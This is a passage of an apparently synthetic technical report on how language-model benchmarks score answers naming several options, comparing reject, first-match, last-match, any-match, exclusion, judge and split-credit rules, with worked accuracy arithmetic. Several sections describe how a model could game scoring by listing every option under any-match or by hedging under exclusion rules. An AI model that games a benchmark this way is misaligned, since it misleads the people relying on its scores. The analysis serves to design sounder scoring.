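# Strict scoring of responses with several candidate answers in language-model benchmarks

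## Responses with several candidate answers and the rules that score them

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers give a model each question, compare its reply with the key, and report accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. Many benchmarks use questions with exactly one right answer, often in multiple-choice form with options labelled A to D. The answer in the key is the *gold answer*. The model replies in free text, which may name two of the options or all four, so whoever writes the scoring code must decide how to score such replies.

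A *candidate answer* is any value, option or name in a response that a scorer could take as the model's answer. A *multiple-candidate response* contains at least two different candidates for the same question, so "B, the answer is B" does not qualify. In this report, strict scoring means marking a multiple-candidate response wrong because it has more than one candidate, even if the gold answer is among them. Other scorers take only the first or last candidate, give credit if any candidate is right, or drop the response from the count.

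### From free text to a mark

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a benchmark as a sequence of five stages: the dataset, the prompt, inference (the model generates its text), extraction and scoring, and aggregation into a single number. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so the final score depends on every stage as well as on the model. Responses with several candidate answers are handled in the fourth stage, extraction and scoring.

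Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, distinguish the *parser*, the code that looks for an answer in the response, from the *fallback*, which is what the scorer does when the parser finds none. In that case, some benchmarks mark the response wrong, others pick an option at random, and others choose the option whose text most resembles the response. The scorer then compares the result with the gold answer. If a response contains several option letters, the parser normally decides which one counts, and the fallback is not used.

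Some benchmarks replace the parser with a *judge*, a second language model that decides whether the response matches the gold answer. Judges are common where answers are free text, because there are no option letters for a parser to find. However, they can give credit too freely. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) first used a judge for its multiple-choice questions too, but switched to a parser for them after a human check revealed this problem.

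Scoring happens after the model has finished writing, so researchers can store the responses once and apply different rules to them. This is called *rescoring*, and it isolates the effect of the rule because nothing else varies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same stored answers by the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school mathematics problems, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. This spread is not due only to responses with several candidates, because the rules differed in the wording they looked for as well as in which number they took.

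### How a second candidate gets into a response

The plainest case is a response such as "B or C", which offers *unresolved alternatives*: candidates among which the response never chooses.

In other responses, the model chooses an answer, but the text also contains other candidates. It may answer C, then correct a mistake and change to B. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, observe that a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers) may answer an ambiguous question and then go on to produce alternatives or re-evaluate its answer. A model may also name an option only to rule it out when working by elimination.

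A response can also contain several candidate answers because the model restates the options. Hasan and Lwowski found that the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking repeats the question's options in its working before it answers, so every option letter appears in the response before the model chooses one. All the scorers they audited searched the entire response, which did no harm when responses were two characters long.

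A model can also keep writing after it has answered. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of bar-exam questions, the older model Llama 2 sometimes answered the question and then invented another one, with its own options and choices, until it hit its length limit. The extra letters belonged to the invented question, and the study's parsing script cut the text where that question began.

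Sometimes a crude parser finds a second candidate that the response doesn't contain. Jo and colleagues show a response in which a rule that takes the last single capital letter as the answer picked up the "C" in a unit of measurement. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) has more than ten options on some questions and had to guard against a parser reading option 12 as options 1 and 2.

How often a response contains several candidate answers depends heavily on how long the response can be. When Hasan and Lwowski asked five vision-language models for only an option letter and allowed 16 tokens (word fragments) of output, just 19 of 8,350 responses contained two option letters, all from one model, Pixtral-12B. A reasoning trace of several hundred words leaves much more room for multiple candidates.

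### Resolved alternatives and incompatible conclusions

Most responses with several candidate answers are easy to interpret because they eventually settle on one. The useful distinction is between these and responses that give two answers without choosing between them. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a version of this distinction in detail. It studies hybrid-thinking models, which can answer either directly or after a stretch of reasoning, and uses a judge to flag four kinds of fault in the final response, one of which is logical contradiction.

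Their test for a contradiction requires that the judge be able to point to two specific passages about the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true. The response must also withdraw neither passage. A solution that derives x = 3, checks it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as its final answer counts as a contradiction. A response does not count if it answers C, retracts that and answers B, or if it weighs several options and picks one.

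Wang and colleagues also do not count a hedge as a contradiction. If a response dates an object to the late Shang period but adds that early Western Zhou is possible, they treat it as uncertain. That is reasonable for finding incoherent writing, but a benchmark scorer needs a single answer to compare with the key, and "B or C" does not give one even though it is coherent. For scoring, unresolved alternatives and incompatible conclusions therefore belong in one category, and corrections and dismissed options in another. A second judge assesses correctness separately from the contradiction label.

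Classifying these responses automatically is hard. Wang and colleagues compared several judge models with human labels on 2,500 responses, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged. F1 ranged from 90.2% to 95.3% for reasoning that leaks into the final response, but from 56.1% to 62.5% for contradiction. Hasan and Lwowski found a related difficulty when people and a judge labelled responses to medical questions as giving a letter, no answer, or several contradictory answers. Almost all the disagreements were over whether a rambling response gave no answer or several.

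The weakest models seem to produce contradictions most often. Wang and colleagues' judge found contradictions in 2.74% of responses, averaged over 25 models with and without thinking. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in its family, the rate was 26.87% without thinking and 34.49% with it. Wang and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often contradictions occur on ordinary benchmarks. The rates are rough even for this benchmark because the judge's F1 was around 60%.

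### The scoring rules

Six treatments of a multiple-candidate response recur in the literature.

- The *reject rule* marks the response wrong because it contains several candidate answers. *CLASH* (2025), a test of whether models notice conflicts between an image and its text, applies it to responses with more than one bracketed option.
- The *first-match rule* scores only the first candidate the parser finds. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents on small models, uses it for multiple-choice questions.
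- The *last-match rule* scores only the last. Jo and colleagues chose it for all their extraction methods so that a model could correct itself.
- The *any-match rule*, also called containment, gives credit if the gold answer appears anywhere in the response.
- *Exclusion* removes the response from the count, so that it is neither right nor wrong and the total shrinks by one.
- A judge reads the response and decides. What it does with several candidates depends on its instructions.

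The table shows each rule's verdict on five short responses to the question "Which planet in the solar system has the greatest mass?" The options are (A) Saturn, (B) Jupiter, (C) Neptune and (D) Earth, and the gold answer is B. The parser looks for option letters anywhere in the text. The rule in the reject column only counts distinct letters. The exclusion column uses a narrow version of the rule, which leaves out a response only if it never settles on an answer and otherwise scores the answer it settles on. The judge is told to require a single final answer and to ignore anything after the question has been dealt with.

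| Response | Reject | First-match | Last-match | Any-match | Exclusion | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B or C." | wrong | right | wrong | right | left out | wrong |
| "C. No, wait: B." | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| "The options are A, B, C and D. Jupiter is heaviest, so B." | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| "Not B. The answer is C." | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
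| "B. Next question: which planet is nearest the Sun? A Venus, B Mars, C Mercury, D Earth. C." | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

The first-match rule and the judge both give three out of five, but they agree on only one response, the last. Two scoring methods can therefore produce the same total while disagreeing on almost every answer. The any-match rule marks all five responses correct, including the one that explicitly dismisses the gold answer. Under this rule, a model could score 100% on any multiple-choice test by listing all the options. The reject rule prevents this, but it also fails three responses whose meaning is clear and correct.

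That drawback depends on where the scorer looks for extra candidates. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025) requires exactly one option letter, but it counts letters only in the text its parser has extracted, not in the whole response. If the parser first isolates the final statement, the restated list in the third response doesn't affect the score, and the reject rule fails mainly responses that end on two answers. The same rule would penalize a model for considering several options if it were applied to a full reasoning trace.

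A parser that returns nothing when it sees two letters implements a reject rule only if the fallback marks empty results wrong. If the fallback guesses at random, "B or C" on a four-option question would earn credit a quarter of the time.

Exclusion rules also vary. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) class a response as invalid if it gives incompatible letters and no final answer, but take the final letter as the answer if the response ends on a clear one. They leave invalid responses out of their main measure, which tracks how often a model abandons a right answer after hearing that someone else chose a wrong one. A broader rule would exclude all five responses in the table. Either rule can exclude far more of one model's responses than another's. Across the paper's main misleading prompts, 11.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses were invalid, compared with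 0.0% of GPT-5.4's. Those figures include refusals and responses with no letter, so they are weak evidence of how many responses gave several answers. Because exclusion can be this uneven, readers need the size of the excluded group alongside the accuracy.

### Neighbouring cases

In some benchmarks, such as SATA-BENCH, questions have several correct options and the model must select all that apply. The scorer then compares the set of options the model selected with the set of correct ones. A multiple-candidate response instead gives several answers to a question that allows only one.

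Different wordings of the same answer don't count as several candidates. For the planet question, "B", "Jupiter" and "B, Jupiter" are the same candidate. The grading criteria in *xVerify* (2025), a project that trains models to check answers, accept the label, the content or both, and treat "12000" and "12,000" as equal. "A, Jupiter" names two different options, but xVerify goes by the content when the two disagree, so this response would count as correct. A parser that looks only for letters would mark it wrong.

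Finally, researchers often draw many responses to each question to allow for randomness in generation; *PHRBench* (2026) draws ten. If each response gives one answer, the answers may differ, but none of the responses is a multiple-candidate response. Combining them belongs to the aggregation stage.

### Two meanings of "strict"

The word "strict" causes confusion because much of the literature uses it to refer to format. *Format-strict scoring* credits only answers written in the requested form, however many answers the response contains. The term usually comes from lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, which offers a filter called "strict-match" and a looser one called "flexible-extract". In the mathematics task that *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) used, strict-match requires the phrase "The answer is" followed by a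 number, while flexible-extract takes the last number in the response.

Neither filter is a reject rule. "The answer is B. On reflection, the answer is C" passes a strict-match filter for letters, which takes one of the two answers. "Jupiter" fails the same filter, although it contains only one candidate and that candidate is correct. A low strict-match score may therefore reflect low *format compliance*, the share of responses that give the answer in the requested form, even if no response contains several candidates.

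The gap between the two filters comes partly from the missing phrase and partly from a different choice of candidate, so it is not a clean measure of format either. The same study found that many responses that failed strict-match held the correct number under flexible-extract. But according to the study, the last number may be an intermediate or unrelated one, and can overturn an answer that strict-match had scored as correct. CLASH combines the two senses in one grading step, which labels the matching of bracketed letters "strict matching" and marks a response with several bracketed options incorrect.

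## What published graders and scoring scripts say about several answers

Written grading rules, whether scoring scripts or prompts for a judge, are the most direct evidence of how a benchmark treats responses with several candidate answers. Besides the verdict, it matters whether the researchers asked the model for a single answer, because giving two letters breaks an instruction only if the model was asked for one. It also matters whether the rule distinguishes answers the model corrected from alternatives it left unresolved.

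### Explicit reject rules

*CLASH* fails responses that contain several bracketed options. Its prompt asks for one option letter in parentheses and no other text, so a reply of "(A) or (C)" does not follow the instruction. The rule has no exception for corrections, so "(A). No, (C)" fails too.

The rule for several matches is stated only for the first step of a relaxed scorer that tries three patterns in order: bracketed letters, then letters without brackets, then the wording of an option. "Red or blue" matches only at the third step, where it matches both options, and the description doesn't specify which one counts. Because the scorer tries bracketed letters first, it can also pick an answer that the response rejects. It scores "(A) is tempting, but the answer is C" as A, because A is the only bracketed option.

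Among judge prompts, the closest counterpart is in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), which studies systems that retrieve documents before answering. The study splits each question into clues, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. The judge must fail a prediction that "gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one", so the rule doesn't apply if the prediction settles on one answer. The judge should also assess only the answer for the entity in the question, so that predictions aren't penalized for mentioning other entities in passing.

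The assistant's instructions require it to end with a single line beginning "Answer:" whenever it states an answer, and this judge receives only the text of that line. In one of the printed conversations, the question is when a particular *Real Housewives* series started, and the gold answer is October 7, 2008. In its second turn, the model gives that date for the Atlanta series and March 4, 2008 for the New York series, then puts the March date on its answer line. The turn is scored wrong because the gold answer appears only outside that line.

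Two turns later the model answers October 7, and the conversation earns full credit because Handa and Azad keep the best score from any turn. A model can therefore give several answers in successive turns without losing credit, although the judge would fail them if they appeared on one line. A separate classifier picks out "hedge" responses, which offer different answers for different hypothetical cases. These are not scored, and a conversation with no scored attempt gets zero.

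The reject rule also applies only to a robustness check, in which the judge rescored three of the study's ten models. The main results use token-level F1, which measures word overlap between the prediction and the gold answer. The answer line "March 4, 2008 or October 7, 2008" would get an F1 of 0.6 because its seven words include all three words of the gold answer, but it would score zero under the judge's instructions.

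### SimpleQA and hedged answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. The judge assigns one of three grades. A response is correct if it contains the whole gold answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer, "even if the contradiction is hedged". It is "not attempted" if it lacks the full gold answer but doesn't contradict it.

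OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates its grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal in a 2022 World Cup match. The gold answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" counts as incorrect, although it contains the gold answer. So does a response that names Weghorst and adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk also scored.

SimpleQA's original grader accepts uncertainty about a single candidate answer. In the full grading prompt, one example response names both of Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that it would have to double-check, and it is graded correct. Another offers three possible pairs of names, one of them right, and is graded incorrect. The grader therefore rejects responses that leave alternatives unresolved, although Wei and colleagues describe this rule in terms of contradiction and never mention a limit on the number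 of answers.

That makes it unclear how a judge should grade corrections. "Van Dijk. No, Weghorst" gives a wrong name and then withdraws it, and none of the prompt's examples contains a withdrawn answer. A judge who took literally the requirement that a correct response contain no incorrect information would fail it. A judge could just as reasonably decide that the response contradicts nothing, since it withdraws van Dijk.

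SimpleQA doesn't seem to instruct models to give only one answer. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev for an independent version of the benchmark, the official prompt contains only the question, and the judge handles hedging. If this secondhand account is right, SimpleQA penalizes models for listing alternatives even though its prompt doesn't rule them out.

### The revised rule in SimpleQA Verified

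A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and rewrote parts of the grading prompt for *SimpleQA Verified*. To find weaknesses in the old prompt, they graded each response ten times at a high randomness setting and read the responses whose grades disagreed most. They list four recurring patterns: correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find, and soft refusals or hedges. None of their printed examples is a list of rival answers, but the new prompt includes a rule for such lists.

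Under the new rule, a response may mention several candidates if it "eventually commits to a single candidate answer", which the judge then assesses. A response that commits to a wrong answer is graded as incorrect, and one that never commits is graded as not attempted. "Van Dijk. No, Weghorst" is now clearly correct. Haas and colleagues say they wanted to ensure that a model gains nothing by listing possible guesses.

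The example with three possible pairs of daughters moves from incorrect to not attempted. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" stays incorrect, presumably because it lists Susan as a third daughter rather than as an alternative. The prompt therefore treats "A or B" differently from "A and B", even though both contain the gold answer and a wrong one.

Some cases remain unclear. The response that names Weghorst and tentatively adds van Dijk could count as committing to Weghorst or as contradicting the gold answer. The prompt's reasons for "not attempted" are also inconsistent. One reason is that the response lacks important information from the gold answer, but the response with three pairs of names contains both daughters' names. To grade it "not attempted", the judge has to rely on the new clause about uncommitted answers and ignore the older reason beside it.

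The change of grade affects SimpleQA's headline F-score, which is 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*) for *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not-attempted responses. An incorrect response adds twice as much to the denominator as one that is not attempted, so the original prompt scored an uncommitted list of guesses lower than "I don't know", while the revised prompt scores them the same. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 50 wrong and leaves 10 unattempted, for an F-score of 42.1%. If ten of the wrong responses were uncommitted lists, the revised prompt would raise the score to 44.4%, with accuracy still at 40%.

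Haas and colleagues don't measure this effect. They compare models' scores on the old and new question sets, but they use the same automatic grader for both, so the comparison reflects the change in questions.

### Other versions of the SimpleQA grader

The same grading prompt can affect scores differently when someone else runs the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a version that uses Google's grading prompt but reports plain accuracy. An uncommitted list is still graded "not attempted", but it lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. This has the same effect on the score as a reject rule that covers unresolved alternatives but does not apply to corrections.

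Epoch AI also asks for a single answer. Since August 27, 2026, it has added a short passage after each question that ends with "Give your single best guess". It did this to stop models from declining to answer. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average rate fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction should also discourage lists, but Epoch AI doesn't report how many responses contained one.

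*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), another factuality benchmark, adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't determine whether the response and the gold answer agree. It also has the judge grade each response three times and averages the results, so a response with several candidates could earn a fraction of a mark if the judge accepts it only once or twice. Of the other rules here, only Handa and Azad's word-overlap score allows fractional marks.

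### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice. Its prompt calls for an explanation, "your chosen answer" and a confidence score, which is effectively a request for one answer. The judge extracts the "final exact answer" from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one. It then compares the extracted answer with the gold answer and must reply "no" if it finds any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence.

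No clause in the prompt mentions several answers. The result for "B or C" depends on what the judge does in the first step. If it extracts the whole phrase, the response should fail under the ambiguity clause. If it decides that there is no final answer, the response also fails. But if it extracts only B, it compares B with the gold answer in the second step and sees no ambiguity. The prompt therefore favors rejection but does not guarantee it. It handles corrections more reliably, because the word "final" directs the judge to the last answer the model settled on.

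*HLE-Verified* (2026) handles extraction differently. The project checks and revises the exam's questions and answers, partly by having models solve the questions again. It prompts models to put the final answer in a box, a standard way of marking results in mathematical typesetting, and to include all the parts if the question has several. It then uses a second prompt to extract the answer, with commas between multiple answers. This suits a question in two parts, but it would also turn "3 or 5" into "3, 5", removing the word that marked the values as alternatives before anyone compared them with the key.

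### Boxed answers and excluded responses

Boxed answers are common in mathematics benchmarks because a script can find them easily. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, ask their Korean reasoning models to box the final answer, check it with a program called math-verify, and mark a response wrong if it has no valid answer. Penalizing a missing answer doesn't determine how to grade a response with two boxes. A script could grade only the first box after the reasoning, or only the last box. Neither rule can detect that the model failed to choose, and the first would credit a right answer even if a later box contradicted it.

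Ravikiran and Vohra's exclusion rule, by contrast, depends on whether the response settles on a final letter.

The table compares the main rules. "No stated rule" means the wording doesn't settle the case, although a judge or script will still produce a result.

| Grader | Request to the model | Several answers, none chosen | Corrected answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLASH*, relaxed script | One letter in parentheses, no other text | Wrong if the letters have brackets; otherwise no stated rule | Same as for unresolved answers | Wrong |
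| Handa and Azad, judge | One final "Answer:" line | Wrong | Judge sees only the "Answer:" line | No score for that turn |
| Wei and colleagues, SimpleQA | Apparently the question alone | Wrong | No stated rule | Not attempted |
| Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA Verified | No stated request for one answer | Not attempted if alternatives; wrong if all asserted | Judge assesses the answer chosen | Not attempted |
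| Epoch AI, same grading prompt | A single best guess | As above, but "not attempted" costs as much as wrong | Judge assesses the answer chosen | Not attempted, with no credit |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Explanation, chosen answer, confidence | No stated rule, but ambiguity is wrong | Judge takes the final answer | Wrong |
| *HLE-Verified*, extraction only | Boxed final answer, with all its parts | Commas between the answers | Takes the boxed answer | Takes the final conclusion in the text |

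### How often the rules apply and whether judges follow them

A clause in a grading prompt could affect a tenth of a model's responses or none of them. Published results rarely show how many, because most graders give responses with several candidate answers a label that also covers other failures. Haas and colleagues, for example, report that 64.5% of Claude Opus 4's responses were "hedged", compared with 0.7% of o3's. Their "hedged" column is the share of responses not attempted, so it counts both lists of answers with no final choice and plain admissions of ignorance.

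Sometimes the combined figure gives an upper limit on how many responses contain several answers or hedge. Under the relaxed scorer in *CLASH*, 16.30% of responses from Phi-3-vision, a small model, were incorrect, meaning they matched no option. That group includes any responses with several bracketed letters. For LLaVA-1.5-7B the figure was 0.00%, so if the script works as described, the reject rule never applied to that model. In Handa and Azad's multi-turn conversations with retrieval, hedges, refusals, empty responses and strings of questions to the user together made up 6.1% of turns when the retriever searched with all the user's messages so far. Hedges alone were therefore rarer.

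It is also hard to know how reliably a judge follows its instructions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on only two. This suggests the grader is reliable overall, but they don't report how many of the 300 contained several candidates. They also had the judge grade a human trainer's answers to 1,000 questions. It marked 56 answers incorrect, of which 15 were right. Because most of the trainer's answers were correct, those 15 make up under 2% of the right answers but more than a quarter of the "incorrect" grades.

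The choice of judge can vary too. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page, from a UK government library of evaluation code, lists GPT-4o as the default judge for the original benchmark and GPT-4.1 for the revised one. Both run with some randomness, and users can substitute another model. When the library's developers repeated Google's test of GPT-5 nano, they got an accuracy of 10.8%, against 10.2% in the paper, and the same share of attempted questions. The totals could be this close even if verdicts on individual responses differed. To test whether a judge applies a clause about several answers, researchers have to give it responses known to contain several and check each verdict.

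## The arithmetic of accuracy under different rules

The rule for scoring responses with several candidate answers affects a model's accuracy only to the extent that the model gives such responses. Three shares are enough to calculate the effect. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the response has one candidate answer, which is right, *m* the share on which it has several candidates, and *h* the share on which it has several including the gold answer. All other responses contain one wrong candidate or none and earn nothing under any of the rules below.

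### Accuracy under each rule

The reject rule credits a response only if it gives a single, correct answer, so accuracy is *c*. The any-match rule also credits responses with several candidates if one of them is the gold answer, so accuracy is *c* + *h*.

First-match and last-match rules credit some of those extra responses. If the gold answer comes first in a fraction *f* of them, first-match accuracy is *c* + *fh*. If it comes last in a fraction *l*, last-match accuracy is *c* + *lh*. When every response names two candidates once each, *l* = 1 − *f*, so a higher *f* raises first-match accuracy and lowers last-match accuracy by the same amount. This relation can fail when responses name more than two candidates or repeat one. If the gold answer is B, "A, B or C" is marked wrong under both rules, while "B, or maybe C. No, B" is marked correct under both.

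Another option is *split credit*, which gives 1/*k* of a mark to a response that names *k* candidates including the gold answer. If all such responses name two, accuracy is *c* + *h*/2. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, used split credit for ARC, a set of school science questions, when a system rated several options equally. The harder part of ARC contains only questions that two simple solvers had both failed, yet those solvers scored 1.02% and 2.03% on its test questions. This happened because Clark and colleagues counted a tie between the right option and a wrong one as a failure when they selected the questions, but gave it part of a mark when they scored the solvers.

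The broad version of exclusion removes every multiple-candidate response from the total, so accuracy is *c*/(1 − *m*). The formulas also work for rules that exempt corrections, such as the one in SimpleQA Verified's grading prompt. Under these rules, a response that settles on one answer counts as having one candidate, so it is not included in *m*.

The reject and any-match scores differ by exactly *h*, and *h* cannot exceed *m*. Counting the multiple-candidate responses is therefore enough to bound the difference, without checking which of them contain the gold answer. First-match, last-match and split-credit scores lie between the reject and any-match scores, as does the score from a judge that credits every response whose only answer is correct and no response that lacks the gold answer. In Hasan and Lwowski's test with very short outputs, only Pixtral-12B ever gave two option letters.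 If all five models answered equal numbers of questions, the upper bound is 1.1 percentage points for Pixtral-12B and zero for the other four.

Exclusion can give a score outside this range. Any-match accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on responses with at most one candidate, *c*/(1 − *m*), and the share of multiple-candidate responses that include the gold answer, *h*/*m*. The exclusion score is just *c*/(1 − *m*), so it is higher than any-match accuracy whenever *c*/(1 − *m*) is above *h*/*m*. A model with *c* = 50%, *m* = 40% and *h* = 10% scores 50% under the reject rule, 60% under any-match and 83.3% under exclusion.

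### When two models change places

Suppose model B leads model A under the reject rule. A overtakes B under any-match when

*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>.

In words, A overtakes B only if its advantage in multiple-candidate responses that include the gold answer is larger than B's lead in single right answers. Since *h*<sub>A</sub> is at most *m*<sub>A</sub>, A cannot overtake B if the share of questions on which it gives several candidates is smaller than B's lead. For first-match, last-match and split credit, the same condition holds with each *h* replaced by *fh*, *lh* or *h*/2, respectively. For exclusion, A leads when *c*<sub>A</sub>/(1 − *m*<sub>A</sub>) is greater than *c*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *m*<sub>B</sub>).

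In an invented test of 1,000 questions, Model A gives 560 single right answers and 120 multiple-candidate responses, 90 of which include the gold answer. Model B gives 600 single right answers and 20 multiple-candidate responses, 15 of which include the gold answer. Scoring under three of the rules in the table also requires the assumption that each multiple-candidate response names two candidates, each once, and that when one of them is the gold answer, it comes first two-thirds of the time.

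| Rule | Accuracy | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | *c* | 56.0% | 60.0% | B |
| Any-match | *c* + *h* | 65.0% | 61.5% | A |
| First-match | *c* + 2*h*/3 | 62.0% | 61.0% | A |
| Last-match | *c* + *h*/3 | 59.0% | 60.5% | B |
| Split credit | *c* + *h*/2 | 60.5% | 60.8% | B |
| Exclusion | *c*/(1 − *m*) | 63.6% | 61.2% | A |

B leads by 40 questions under the reject rule. A has 75 more multiple-candidate responses that include the gold answer, so it finishes 35 ahead under the any-match rule. Both models include the gold answer in 75% of their multiple-candidate responses, so A gains more only because it gives six times as many such responses.

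The two models would tie under a rule that credited 40/75, or 53%, of the responses that contain the gold answer among others. First-match and last-match each score only one answer per response, but here first-match credits more than 53% and ranks A higher, while last-match credits less and ranks B higher. Neither ranking is a mistake, because B more often gives the right answer alone, while A more often includes it somewhere in its response.

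The exclusion scores are harder to compare, because A's covers 880 questions and B's covers 980. If A tends to name several options when a question is hard, its 880 questions are easier on average. Scoring both models only on questions where neither gave several candidates would remove that difference but leave fewer questions in the test.

### The incentive to list several answers

The same arithmetic gives the expected score when a model lists several options on purpose. If a model names *k* of a question's *n* options at random, the gold answer is among them with probability *k*/*n*, which is also the expected score under any-match. On a four-option question, two random letters therefore earn 50% on average, and all four earn 100%. The reject rule gives an average of 1/*n* for one random letter and nothing for two or more. Split credit gives (*k*/*n*) × (1/*k*) = 1/*n*, however many letters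 the model names. Clark and colleagues' baseline that selected every option scored 25.02%, the same as the average for a single random guess.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), which trains models to put several distinct candidates in one response, relates any-match credit to pass@*K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds. When only one answer is right, rewarding a list of *K* candidates that includes it amounts to optimizing pass@*K*. A model that lists three answers under any-match is therefore better compared with other models' pass@3 than with their single-answer accuracy.

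A model usually does better than random guessing and assigns some options higher probabilities than others. Under any-match scoring, its expected score is the sum of the probabilities of the options it lists, so adding an option never lowers it. Under split credit, the expected score is the average of those probabilities. Adding a less likely answer to the most likely one lowers the average, so no list has a higher expected score than the most likely answer alone.

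Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*. Suppose a rule gives *g*(*k*) marks to a list of *k* answers that includes the right one, with *g*(1) = 1. The expected score is *g*(*k*) times the total probability of the answers on the list. If *g*(*k*) is below 1/*k* for every list longer than one, the best strategy is always to name only the likeliest answer. The reject rule sets *g*(*k*) to zero for those lists, which is far stricter than needed to discourage hedging. At exactly 1/*k*, a list of answers tied for likeliest has the same expected score as any one of them alone, and no list does better.

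Some school and university tests use a penalty instead. *A Comparison of Conventional and Liberal (Free-Choice) Multiple-Choice Tests* (Jennings and Bush, 2006) analyses tests in which candidates may tick any number of options, gain one mark for the right one and lose 1/(*n* − 1) of a mark for each wrong one, where *n* is the number of options. Ticking an option with probability *p* of being right changes the expected score by (*np* − 1)/(*n* − 1). This is positive whenever *p* is above 1/*n*, so candidates gain nothing on average from blind guessing but can still gain by hedging between options they have reason to think likely. The table gives expected scores for a model that assigns four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% and lists the options in that order.

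| Options named | Any-match | Split credit | Reject | Penalty of 1/3 per wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 95% | 31.7% | 0% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding responses that contain several answers gives a model an incentive to hedge on hard questions, because leaving out a question raises its expected accuracy if its chance of getting that question right is below its accuracy on the rest. In the extreme case, a model could give a single correct answer to one easy question in a 1,000-question benchmark, give two answers to each of the others and score 100%.

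A response that includes the right answer among *k* candidates arguably deserves more than 1/*k* of a mark. Mortier and colleagues object that split credit does not reward caution. If ten diagnoses out of a hundred each have a 10% chance of being right, naming all ten earns no more on average than picking one. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) compares a doctor who guesses between two diseases with one who always names both. Each averages half a mark, though the second is more honest about what is known. The paper proposes giving a correct pair between 0.65 and 0.8 of a mark. With only two possible answers and a value of 0.65, naming both scores better on average for anyone less than 65% sure of either. That is sensible for a doctor who can order another test, but on a benchmark that asks for one answer, it would reward models for giving more than one.

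Evidence from students fits the split-credit calculation. *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests* (Otoyo and Bush, 2018) had undergraduates answer each of 20 questions twice, once with a single choice and once with as many choices as they liked under split credit. Average marks in the three tests were 10.85, 10.62 and 10.52 with a single choice, and 10.50, 10.26 and 10.52 under split credit. Across 200 completed assessments, the single-choice mark was higher in 101 and the split-credit mark in 52. Otoyo and Bush had expected a small gap, because a cautious student who adds a second choice loses half a mark whenever the first was right.

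Split credit can deter random guessing only by people who dislike risk, because a blind guess among *n* options earns 1/*n* on average, the same as ticking every option. *An axiomatization of multiple-choice test scoring* (Zapechelnyuk, 2015) nonetheless lists discouraging random guessing among the rule's merits.

### Penalties and abstention when the model knows the rule

All these calculations assume that a model chooses the response with the highest expected score. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested how 31 models respond to six scoring schemes from education, none of them a reject rule. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the harder, graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each prompt described the scoring, so the results reflect both the scheme's arithmetic and any effect of that description on the answers.

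On a question with *n* options, negative marking gives one point for a right answer, subtracts 1/(*n* − 1) for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. Applied to answers a model has already given, it can lower the score but not raise it. The table compares scores calculated this way with what four models actually scored on MMLU, where questions have four options. The calculated column assumes that every answer not marked right named a wrong option. "Reworded prompt" is a control that keeps ordinary scoring but rephrases the instructions.

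| Model | Ordinary scoring | Reworded prompt | Penalty applied to the ordinary answers (calculated) | Penalty announced, abstaining allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.7 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 76.7 |
| Command R+ | 75.1 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 61.8 |
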